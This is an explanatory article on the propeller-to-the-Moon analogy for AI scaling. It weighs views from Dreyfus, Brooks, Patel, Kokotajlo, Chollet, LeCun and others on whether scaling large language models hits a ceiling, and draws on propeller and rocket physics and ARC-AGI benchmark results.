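# The propeller-to-the-Moon analogy for AI scaling, and whether capability gains level off

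## The analogy and the three claims inside it

The propeller-to-the-Moon analogy is an argument that today's artificial intelligence (AI) cannot reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger. It compares enlarging current AI systems to trying to fly to the Moon in a propeller aircraft. The engine works well near the ground but loses efficiency with height. At some altitude it can lift the aircraft no further, however much power the builders add, so reaching the Moon requires a rocket instead. The argument is mostly about large language models (LLMs), which learn to continue text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have improved these models for years largely by making them bigger, and people disagree about how far that can go.

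The propeller wording has no known author. The analogy also circulates with a tree, a ladder, a winged aircraft or a load of jet fuel in place of the propeller, and the differences matter.

### Trees, ladders and aircraft

An early version of the analogy, about climbing a tree, appears in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation. Dreyfus reviewed about a decade of AI research and thought he saw a pattern of dramatic success on easy tasks, followed by diminishing returns and disenchantment. His clearest case was machine translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the field, but programs still could not choose the right word from its context. The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress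 as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the Moon.

The mistake is called the first-step fallacy. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation. Dreyfus used it for the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum with true AI at its end, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, told the story with a monkey in the tree. Mitchell found that in later decades admirers similarly described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward general AI.

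In *The First-Step Fallacy*, Bergstrom and West make this charge against people who answer every shortcoming of present-day LLMs by saying that the models will only get better. The first shortcoming they list is mathematics, which LLMs have since become much better at. Their logical point still holds, because fast progress in the past does not guarantee more. But pointing out the fallacy only removes one reason for confidence that progress will continue, without giving a reason to think it won't.

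The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used a similar analogy in *The New Yorker* in 2012. He wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on data, was a better ladder, but that a better ladder does not necessarily get you to the Moon. Marcus later put the line on a slide and asked what should come next if ever-taller ladders fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

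The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the fullest aviation version in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020) and presents it as a more detailed telling of the ladder story. In his analogy, AI research from 1956 onwards got people into the air in balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Deep learning then solved the engine's power-to-weight problem, and powered flight began. Human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and Brooks argues that no improvement to the basic architecture of current AI over the next hundred years will get there. Rockets share some technology with aircraft but work on different principles.

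Brooks expects current AI to have enormous economic, cultural and geopolitical effects, as aircraft did, and to improve radically, as aircraft engines did after 1903. He acknowledges that he held the belief before he found the analogy. Shorter versions of the analogy leave out his point that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, surface gravity would double, and today's chemical rockets would probably fail to put people into orbit. People two hundred years ago could not have said whether such rockets would reach the Moon, and Brooks thinks we are equally ignorant about what human-level intelligence requires.

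Brooks holds that we do not know what the goal demands, but also that we surely know winged aircraft will not reach it, and these claims are in tension. They are consistent for aviation because a wing needs air, and the air runs out long before the Moon. For AI, someone has to identify what plays the role of air. The essay expresses a conviction that current methods lack something of that sort, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. A reader objects on different grounds in a comment beneath the essay, arguing that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while there may be many useful partial minds between present AI and a human mind, each of which could teach builders something about the rest.

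The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced the jet fuel version of the analogy in *Will scaling work?*, which he wrote about eight months after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic observes that LLMs reason poorly after training on as much data as a person would see in 20,000 years, so perhaps two billion years' worth would also fail. He then says that an airplane cannot get to the Moon on any amount of jet fuel. He presents the failure of more data as only a possibility, but compares it to something impossible.

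The Skeptic also argues that there is too little compute and data. He estimates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ arithmetical operations, a billion times more than the largest models of that date had used, and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. The jet-fuel remark is a separate argument, which is meant to hold even if compute and data were unlimited.

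### What developers scale

Scaling a model means improving it by increasing its size, training data or compute while keeping the method the same. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an account of the debate as it stood in 2026. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data.

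AI models use compute at several stages. The first and broadest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. In early versions, people rewarded the answers they liked. According to Transformer, developers increasingly place the model in a practice environment of tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems or mathematical proofs, and an automatic checker decides which attempts earn a reward. Training then adjusts the model toward the attempts that score well. The model also uses compute whenever somebody runs it, which is called inference compute. OpenAI's o1 routinely used more inference compute by working through a long chain of reasoning before answering.

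These can be scaled separately, so a report that "scaling" has stalled may be true of one and false of another. Willison (2024) reported that by December 2024 the prevailing view had become that enlarging models was finished and inference compute was the way forward. The analogy leaves open whether switching from scaling one to scaling another counts as a new engine.

Developers track pre-training by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss at that position is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one that gave it one in a hundred scores 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over a large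 body of text, and lower is better. It cannot fall to zero on real writing, because nobody can predict every next word. The irreducible loss is the part that would remain however large the model and its data became.

Loss is precise and tends to change smoothly, but it is a poor measure of what people mean by capability. Patel's Skeptic points out that models already predict the next token better than people do, so if low loss were the same as general intelligence, they would have overtaken us some time ago. Capability has to be measured separately, and the result depends on the test. When Patel wrote, the leading models appeared to match or beat the average person on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can complete real changes to software, GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Claude 2 scored 4.8%. Those scores are long out of date, but the gap between the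 two tests shows that a single score can establish little about a model's capability.

A plateau in such scores, a period in which measured capability stays roughly level, is also hard to interpret because people can disagree about its cause. The Skeptic pointed to Google's Gemini Ultra, which by one estimate used almost five times as much compute as GPT-4 but scored about the same on standard tests. The Believer answered that Google had probably not caught up with OpenAI's training methods.

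### Shrinking returns, a ceiling, and a goal above it

With those terms in hand, the analogy comes apart into three claims:

- Returns to scaling shrink: each further unit of input buys a smaller gain.
- Scaling has a ceiling: there is a level of capability that no further amount of the same input can exceed.
- The goal lies above that ceiling.

The propeller analogy fits only if all three claims are true, because a propeller loses efficiency as it climbs, it cannot pass a certain height, and the Moon is above that height. The analogies of climbing a tree or a ladder to the Moon leave out the diminishing returns. Each rung of a ladder raises the climber as much as the last, until the ladder ends. An AI method could in principle also improve steadily and then stop, so steady gains do not prove that there is no ceiling.

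Hardly anyone disputes that returns shrink. In a November 2024 comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, an early advocate of scaling, said that returns in AI had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured the decline and used it to design their models. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern says that people who announce diminishing returns as news really mean that results were worse than the established curves predicted, which would be news. The two claims are easy to confuse. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, claims that LLMs are hitting a wall because compute grows ten- to a hundredfold while accuracy barely moves. Steeply diminishing returns would also produce such small gains, so it takes further evidence to show that there is a wall.

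Figures from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, show how far returns can shrink without stopping. They measure the share of AI-written computer programs that pass their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. The projected rate was about 80% for a billion-dollar model and 90% for a trillion-dollar model. An extra percentage point costs about $9 million in the first step and about $100 billion in the last, but the predicted score keeps rising. Scores can't go above 100%, but that is a limit of the test. CSET adds that the best actual pass rates had already beaten these predictions because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

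Shrinking returns do not imply a ceiling. If capability equals log₁₀ C, where C is the amount of compute, then going from 10 units of compute to 100 adds one unit of capability. Going from 100 to 1,000 also adds one unit, but takes ten times as much added compute. Each added unit of compute contributes less than the one before, yet enough compute will take capability past any level. If capability instead equals 1 − 1/C, returns also shrink, but there is a ceiling. Capability is 0.9 at 10 units of compute, 0.99 at 100 and 0.999 at 1,000, and it never reaches 1.

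The logarithmic case should not comfort believers too much, because a goal ten steps further up would take ten billion times as much compute, and nobody may be able or willing to pay for it. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel recalls that Boeing once treated the 747 as a sideshow to its planned supersonic airliner. Some sixty years later, airliners still largely resemble the 747. Supersonic passenger flight is physically possible, but it costs too much and makes too much noise for the hours it saves. Airliner speeds therefore levelled off well short of any physical limit, and Raffel wonders whether progress in language models will level off for similar reasons.

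Even if capability has a ceiling, the ceiling may be above the goal. If capability equals 1 − 1/C, where C is compute, a goal of 0.95 needs only 20 units of compute, while no amount is enough for a goal of 1.2. Every aircraft has a maximum altitude, and nearly all of them reach their destinations below it. Patel took this view of LLMs when he spoke for himself at the end of his debate. He thought a model that got down to the irreducible loss would be clever enough to automate most cognitive labour, but he was unsure whether developers could find the data to get anywhere near it. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

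In 1965, Dreyfus asked whether AI was on a continuum like velocity, where progress gets harder as one nears the speed of light, or faced a discontinuity, like the man climbing a tree to reach the Moon. Paul Armer, whose essay he was answering, had granted that machines might have an upper bound but argued that nothing showed that the machines of the day were close to it. Dreyfus replied that the difficulties AI was then having suggested the boundary was near.

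He was wrong about where the ceiling lay for digital computers. He thought they could handle chess only to a small extent and could not translate natural language at all, but human grandmasters now train against a chess engine. The programs he had examined, however, ran on rules that people wrote by hand, while LLMs learn from data through networks of a kind that most of the field had set aside by the early 1970s. So he may have been right that hand-written rules had a ceiling but wrong to apply it to the computers that ran them. Any claim about a ceiling is about a particular method, and whether it holds depends a good deal on how broadly that method is defined. Brooks defines it very broadly, since he rules out a century of improvements to the basic architecture as well as enlargement alone.

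More recent statements that sound alike also need to be distinguished. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company in 2025 that merely scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling and that an age of research has returned, "just with big computers". That is a judgement about where the next gains will come from, and it doesn't imply any ceiling. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

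## Why a propeller cannot reach the Moon and a rocket can

### What a propeller needs from the air

A propeller works by throwing air backwards. Its blades are rotating wings, and as they drive air to the rear, the air pushes the aircraft forward. Engineers often simplify the propeller to a flat disc that air passes through and leaves at a higher speed. On that model, NASA's *Propeller Thrust* gives the thrust as

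thrust = ½ × air density × disc area × (exit speed² − flight speed²)

where both speeds are relative to the aircraft. Thrust is therefore proportional to air density. If the density halves and nothing else changes, so does the thrust.

Efficiency is a separate matter. It is the share of the propeller's power that moves the aircraft forward instead of stirring up the air behind it. A textbook chapter, Embry-Riddle's *Fundamentals of Propulsion Systems*, derives the ideal value:

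efficiency = 2 ÷ (1 + exit speed ÷ flight speed)

The efficiency is 91% if the air leaves 20% faster than the aircraft is flying, and 50% if it leaves three times as fast. It reaches 100% only when the air isn't sped up at all, which produces no thrust. The best approach is to take in a lot of air and speed it up slightly. SMU's *Efficiency* points out that this requires a large propeller.

Air density does not appear in the efficiency formula. The usual version of the analogy, in which the propeller gets less efficient as it climbs, confuses two different limits.

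The speed of sound is one limit on propellers. Blade tips move faster than the aircraft because they spin as well as travel forward. According to NASA, as the aircraft speeds up, some of the air over the blades goes supersonic, and the resulting shock waves waste power. According to Embry-Riddle, this generally confines turboprops, which use gas turbines to drive their propellers, to below about 0.4 to 0.5 times the speed of sound, or about 0.6 with advanced blades. Swept blades can delay these losses, according to Embry-Riddle's *Aircraft Propellers*, and *Flight Testing of Fixed-Wing Aircraft* cites NASA research in which propellers could stay more than 80% efficient at 0.8 times the speed of sound.

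The other limit is thinning air, which no blade design can overcome because a propeller produces no thrust without air. Even where there is enough air to fly, flight takes more power as the air thins. The lift on a wing depends on air density multiplied by the square of the speed, so in air a quarter as dense, the same aircraft has to fly twice as fast to stay up. If the air also leaves the propeller twice as fast, the thrust and ideal efficiency stay the same. But power is thrust multiplied by speed, so the aircraft needs twice the power.

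The table applies this rule to an aircraft that needs to fly at 10 metres per second at sea level. The air densities come from the standard atmosphere, a reference model of average conditions.

| Height | Air density, as a share of sea level | Speed and power needed, relative to sea level | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 7% | 3.7 times | 37 m/s |
| 30 km | 1.5% | 8 times | 82 m/s |
| 50 km | 0.08% | 35 times | 345 m/s |
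| 100 km | 0.00005% | 1,500 times | 15 km/s |

At 50 km, the whole aircraft, not just its blade tips, would have to fly at about the speed of sound. At 100 km, it would have to fly faster than a satellite in low orbit, which stays up without wings.

The 10 metres per second is roughly the sea-level speed of NASA's Helios, an uncrewed flying wing 75 metres across. Its electric motors ran on solar power, so unlike piston engines they did not need air to burn fuel. It was also very light, at about 4 kilograms per square metre of wing. Helios reached 29.5 km near the Hawaiian island of Kauai on 13 August 2001, according to *Meteorological Support of the Helios World Record High Altitude Flight* (Teets, Donohue and Wright, 2002). Earlier aircraft in the same series had reached 15.4 km in 1995 and 24.4 km in 1998. Helios also flew higher than the record for a jet in sustained level flight, which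 was 25.9 km according to SpaceRef's *Solar-powered Helios aims for record altitude*.

Helios also gained less height per hour as it rose. It climbed about 6.2 km between 1 and 2 p.m., then took more than two hours to climb the last 5.5 km. Thin air was probably only part of the reason, since the sun that powered the motors was also getting lower. Guinness World Records' *Highest propeller driven flight by an aircraft* still lists the flight as the record. The Moon is about 384,400 km away on average, 13,000 times as far as Helios climbed.

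### What a rocket pays for speed

A rocket carries everything it throws backwards, including the oxygen to burn its fuel, so it does not need air. But it has to lift all that material. Early in the flight, most of the engine's work goes into accelerating propellant that the rocket will burn later. To gain a given amount of speed, the rocket has to throw away a fixed fraction of its remaining mass.

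The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the resulting formula in 1903, the year the Wright brothers first flew. Synapse's *The Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* gives it in a form equivalent to

mass ratio = exp(velocity change ÷ exhaust speed)

The mass ratio is the rocket's mass with all its propellant divided by its mass with none. The notation exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

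A rocket burning kerosene and liquid oxygen has an exhaust speed of roughly 3 km/s. To reach low orbit, it must change its velocity by about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The mass ratio is exp(9.4 ÷ 3), or about 23, so each tonne that reaches orbit requires 23 tonnes on the launch pad. Sending the rocket on towards the Moon, without landing it there, takes another 3.1 km/s and raises the mass ratio to exp(12.5 ÷ 3), or about 64.

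Each further 3 km/s multiplies the launch mass by about 2.7, so speed grows with the logarithm of mass, just as capability grew with the logarithm of compute in the earlier example. Reaching the Moon takes a finite change in velocity, and therefore a finite amount of propellant, though that amount rises steeply with the velocity required. If Earth had twice its diameter, as Brooks imagined, the velocity needed for orbit would roughly double. That would square the mass ratio, from 23 to more than 500.

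The calculation so far ignores the weight of the tanks and engines, which has to be included in the tonne that arrives. Suppose they weigh 5% as much as the propellant. Adding propellant then means adding tank, so there is a limit to what engineers can gain by only making the rocket bigger, too. The mass ratio can never exceed 21, and with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the velocity change can never exceed 9.1 km/s, which is just short of orbit.

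Engineers get past it with staging, which means stacking several rockets and dropping each one when it is empty. With three stages that share the work equally, and the same 5% for tanks and engines, about 1% of the launch mass can be payload sent to the Moon. Real rockets also carry little payload for their mass. In the abstract for the 2015 Caltech lecture *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, the astronaut Don Pettit says that a rocket ready to launch into orbit is 85 to 90% propellant and less than 2% useful payload.

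In the idealised calculations above, each further 10 km of height roughly doubles the power the aircraft needs, and each further 2 km/s roughly doubles the mass of the rocket. The aircraft's power requirement stops following this pattern when it nears the speed of sound, and eventually there is too little air to fly in. Someone who knew only how much power flights below 20 km needed, and nothing about air, could not have predicted this.

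If each equal gain in AI capability multiplies the cost of training, AI could be following either the rocket's cost curve or the propeller's at low altitude. Determining which requires some knowledge of why the costs rise.

### How engineers foresaw the propeller's limit

Aircraft designers had that kind of knowledge. The historian Edward Constant called their situation a "presumptive anomaly" in *The origins of the turbojet revolution* (1980). In a presumptive anomaly, scientific theory implies that the existing technology will fail or work badly under conditions it has yet to meet, or that a very different technology would do much better. The existing technology has not failed at this point, and may still be improving.

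In the 1920s, propeller aircraft were getting steadily faster. Aerodynamic theory suggested that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly at close to the speed of sound, where propellers would work badly. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The German Hans von Ohain developed one independently, and the first jet aircraft flew on 27 August 1939, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006). *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of jet propulsion research at an American government laboratory, reports that by 1939, nine years after Whittle's patent application, the fastest aircraft were running into dangerous effects of air compressing at high speed.

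This foresight was incomplete. A NASA history quotes the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, who remembered designers around 1941 as "rather frantic" over the unexpected difficulties of flying near the speed of sound. They thought the theory had failed. The case against propellers was also weaker than it might have looked, since later blades worked well at speeds where earlier ones did not. The jet engine avoided the propeller's problem with speed, but it also needs air, so it cannot reach the Moon either. Engineers can correctly judge that a method is nearing its limit and still replace it with one that falls short of the goal.

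No equivalent theory for neural networks is generally accepted. Such a theory would have to identify what plays the role of air, show how capability depends on it, and derive that relationship from the way networks learn, so that it covered models nobody has built yet. A shortage of training data would not count as a lack of air, because it is more like a shortage of fuel.

The formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute are mostly curves fitted to earlier training runs. They are like a record of how fast an aircraft climbed on past flights. A pilot could extend that record on paper to any height, but nothing in it would show that the air runs out.

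Mathematical proofs about neural networks do not settle this question. In 1989 George Cybenko showed that a simple kind of network, if it is large enough, can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. So there is no ceiling on which of these functions networks can represent. But the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist. It does not guarantee that training would find them, or that the training data would contain enough information to identify them.

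People who expect scaling to succeed also lack a theory. Decades before anyone built a Moon rocket, Tsiolkovsky's formula let engineers calculate how much propellant one would need. Nobody can do the same calculation for human-level intelligence, because nobody knows what to put in place of the 12.5 km/s.

### The engines of 1903

The other side also has an analogy from aviation. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines two people in the late 1800s arguing about when humans will fly. Shorty thinks engine power and weight are what matter. Once an engine matches bird muscle in power for its weight, he expects a flying machine within a few years. Longs replies that nobody understands how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them.

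Kokotajlo compares this with a present-day argument about brains. In the second argument, Shorty thinks the size of a neural network and the length of its training are the key factors. Longs lists things brains do that researchers cannot explain or copy, such as learning from far less data.

Shorty was right about flight. A research assistant gathered figures on the power and weight of historical engines, which show that engines improved steadily and that powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he looked at any data. He concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it. The data are rough, because figures for many early engines were missing and the value for bird muscle comes from a single species.

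He explains that more power makes the design problem easier. Only a very good design will fly with a weak engine, but many crude designs will fly with an engine a hundred times as powerful for its weight. He adds that power does not rescue a design that is simply wrong, and that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have worked even with a hundred times the power. Similarly, he thinks larger networks and longer training make it easier to find an AI design that works, even if enlarging any particular design may achieve nothing.

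To illustrate how crude a powerful machine could be, he described a U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that the low centre of gravity would not have kept it stable. The mistake does not refute his argument, but it is awkward because his Shorty had treated stability as a detail.

The Wright brothers' work raises a similar doubt. *Brains, Planes, Blimps and Algorithms*, an essay arguing that AI is more like a brain than an algorithm, stresses that the brothers studied birds, made simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. They also had no theory of propellers to draw on. According to Embry-Riddle, they tested blades in their own tunnel and found that long, thin, twisted ones made the best use of their engine's limited power. Kokotajlo could reply that engines were improving every year, so somebody would soon have managed to fly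 with worse propellers. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the engine data how long it would have taken.

He himself calls flight weak evidence, and says he would like to see a survey of other inventions that had a model in nature. Nuclear fusion might count against him. Stars show that fusion works, and physicists have known for decades that it depends on temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas, yet no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

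The essay works better as a reply to sceptics who argue that human-level AI must be far off because engineers cannot reproduce something the brain does. In 1900 people could have made the same argument about aeroplanes by pointing to the soaring, flapping or energy efficiency of birds, but aeroplanes turned out not to need any of them. Kokotajlo asks sceptics to show both that powerful AI probably needs whatever is missing and that researchers won't work it out soon after they have large enough models.

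Kokotajlo illustrates this with a made-up argument about learning from little data. An AI that managed a company might need to learn about as quickly as a person does, because otherwise the world would change, or its mistakes would ruin the company, before it had enough experience. If the trend also showed that much larger networks would still learn too slowly, that would be a good reason to expect a long wait. Kokotajlo did not accept this conclusion, because he had not checked the supporting claims and thought some were false.

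This does not answer the propeller analogy, though, because the Wright brothers' goal was in the air, where birds had already shown that wings and muscle were enough to fly. The Moon is outside the air, where extra engine power does not help a propeller. Kokotajlo's engine data can show that power made up for ignorance about birds, but not whether human-level intelligence is more like flying or more like reaching the Moon.

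Human brains give us some reason to think that scaling AI is more like flying than like reaching the Moon. Brains are physical networks that learn, so at least one machine of roughly that sort has reached the goal, whereas no bird has reached the Moon. The strength of this evidence depends on whether brains and artificial networks learn in similar enough ways. Kokotajlo's Longs points out that artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network to adjust its connections, and that brains seem to do something else. If that difference is like the one between flapping and fixed wings, the example of the brain favours scaling. If it is more like the difference between a propeller and a rocket, the brain shows only that the goal is possible.

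## The view that current methods have a ceiling

Several researchers think they know what current AI will run out of, as an aircraft runs out of air. Their proposals differ, and not all imply a ceiling.

### Familiar patterns and new problems

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks LLMs struggle with problems that don't fit familiar patterns. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that definition, a program can play superb chess without being very intelligent if it needed millions of practice games to learn.

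Chollet describes an LLM as a huge store of small programs extracted from its training text. A prompt retrieves some of them, and the model blends them into an answer. This works for problems close to the training data, including many that look hard. A new kind of problem requires the model to put together a new program, which Chollet thinks LLMs can't do reliably.

Chollet's evidence includes chatbots' mistakes on easy questions that resemble well-known ones. At the AGI-24 conference in August 2024, he gave the example of asking whether ten kilograms of steel are heavier than one kilogram of feathers. Early chatbots tended to answer that they weigh the same, because the familiar riddle compares a kilogram of each. Developers have since fixed many such mistakes, but Chollet argued that they did so largely by paying people to write corrected answers. Each correction covers only one case and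 similar ones, so people must keep writing more.

He would combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces a set of examples. He would use the neural network to guess which programs to try first.

If Chollet is right, a model's success depends more on how familiar a problem is than on how complicated it is. Enlarging the model should raise its scores on tests that resemble its training data, but barely change its scores on tests with new rules. That would be a ceiling, at least for new problems. But the argument depends on a clear difference between recombining patterns and adapting to novelty, which may not exist. A model could learn very general patterns, such as how to make a guess and check it against examples, and using those on an unfamiliar problem would look much like adapting to it.

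### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun argues that a model can learn only a limited amount about the physical world from text. People learn how objects move, fall and break by watching and handling them, years before they can read. Writers assume their readers know this, so they rarely spell it out.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun compared the data used to train a large language model with the visual data a young child takes in. The model had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, by LeCun's estimate, takes in about 20 million bytes of visual information per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much as the model's training data.

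Bytes are a poor measure of information because one moment of vision is usually almost the same as the next. LeCun accepts that vision is repetitive but considers this an advantage, because a learner can only find regularities in data that has them. A stronger objection is that people blind from birth develop normal intelligence without any visual data, although they still learn about objects by touch.

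LeCun wants to build systems around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. The system could then compare plans before acting on one. He thinks the world model should learn a simplified description of a scene and predict how that changes, rather than predict every detail. Most details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and don't matter, in his view. In September 2026 he was still calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He has separately argued that an LLM's errors compound as it writes.

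If LeCun is right, models trained on text will remain poor at physical work and at planning in unfamiliar surroundings, even if they become very good at mathematics or law. His argument implies a ceiling on what text can teach, because more text would leave out the same things. But developers also train models on images and video, and the systems LeCun hopes to build are also neural networks that learn from data. He therefore rules out a much narrower method than Brooks does.

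### Learning after training

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, emphasises that an LLM's parameters stay fixed once its training ends. Anything it learns afterwards has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. A person's brain keeps changing, so someone who spends a year on a research problem comes to understand it differently, and their ideas the next year build on that understanding.

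Byrnes thinks human history shows how much this matters. People invented language, science and industry without examples to copy. He doubts that a large group of LLMs cut off from new human writing could do something similar, because they would accumulate notes but the models reading them would not change.

Dwarkesh Patel, who had grown more doubtful that AGI was close, made a related argument in June 2025. He compared training an LLM for a job to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes. Patel did not think anyone could learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes were.

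On this view, models should do well at tasks that fit within their context window and badly at jobs that take months of accumulated experience, and making the models larger would not help. This ceiling applies to a model with fixed parameters and context window, but developers can lengthen the window, get the model to keep better notes, or retrain it on its own work. Nobody has shown that these remedies eventually stop helping.

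Byrnes expects somebody to find a different kind of learning algorithm, and thinks it may need far less compute than LLMs do. So his scepticism about LLMs does not lead him to expect slow progress in AI.

### Rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues studied a different problem in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), looking at models that learn to match images with captions and models that generate images from text. Developers often call these models "zero-shot" learners, meaning that they can handle a category without being trained specifically for it. The researchers asked whether the models had in fact seen most of those categories many times.

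They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in both an image and its caption, in training sets of about 3 million to 400 million pairs. For the matching models, they compared these counts with accuracy on 17 sets of images to classify, including sets of birds, cars and aircraft, and on two tests of finding the right image for a caption or the reverse.

Accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. If each tenfold increase added ten percentage points, a model that scored 30% on a concept with 100 examples would need 10,000 examples to reach 50% and a million to reach 70%. Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern when they controlled for how closely the test images resembled the training images.

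These returns shrink steeply, but the curve doesn't imply a ceiling. Most concepts are rare, and collecting ten times as many images from the same sources gives every concept roughly ten times as many examples, so the rare ones stay just as far behind the common ones. The curve also can't usefully predict performance on concepts that never appear in the training data, which is the case Chollet cares about most. The results come from image models, so they don't show that LLMs learn equally slowly, or that a better training method would.

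### How many researchers agree

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling is enough to reach AGI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people as part of a panel report on the future of AI research. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

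The survey shows that the sceptics are not a fringe group, but it doesn't show that they believe in a ceiling. A researcher who expected returns to shrink until nobody could afford the next step would give the same answer as one who expected progress to stop. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, since some respondents may have been thinking only of larger models trained on more text, while others may have included the newer reasoning models.

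Someone can expect steady gains and still think that scaling will fall short, as Ilya Sutskever did in his interview with Patel on 25 November 2025. He spoke of a return to an age of research, and thought that making models 100 times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they can do.

Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on tests but so much worse in practical work. He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expected the second to have the better career, and thought current models were a more extreme version of the first.

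After the interview he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Both could be true if scaling improves the skills a model can gain through practice but not how quickly it learns new ones. He didn't say what he thought was missing, so his claim is hard to test. Chollet has proposed a test for his own version of the claim.

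### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, where a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to fill with yellow every area enclosed by green lines. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising the answers to others should not help much.

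The puzzles are fairly easy for people. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, since a task could be included even if most of the people who tried it failed.

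The foundation bases its official scores on tasks it keeps off the web, so that models can't learn the answers in training. It keeps one set fully private and uses another, "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers.

For years the results fitted Chollet's prediction. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only about 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model like o1, scored about 76%, or 87% with more inference compute. Chollet accepted this was a breakthrough. He also said no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same result, and speculated that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning much as a program-synthesis system searches through programs.

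ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, was harder for AI. A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. The top score in July 2026 was 92.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% that month, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

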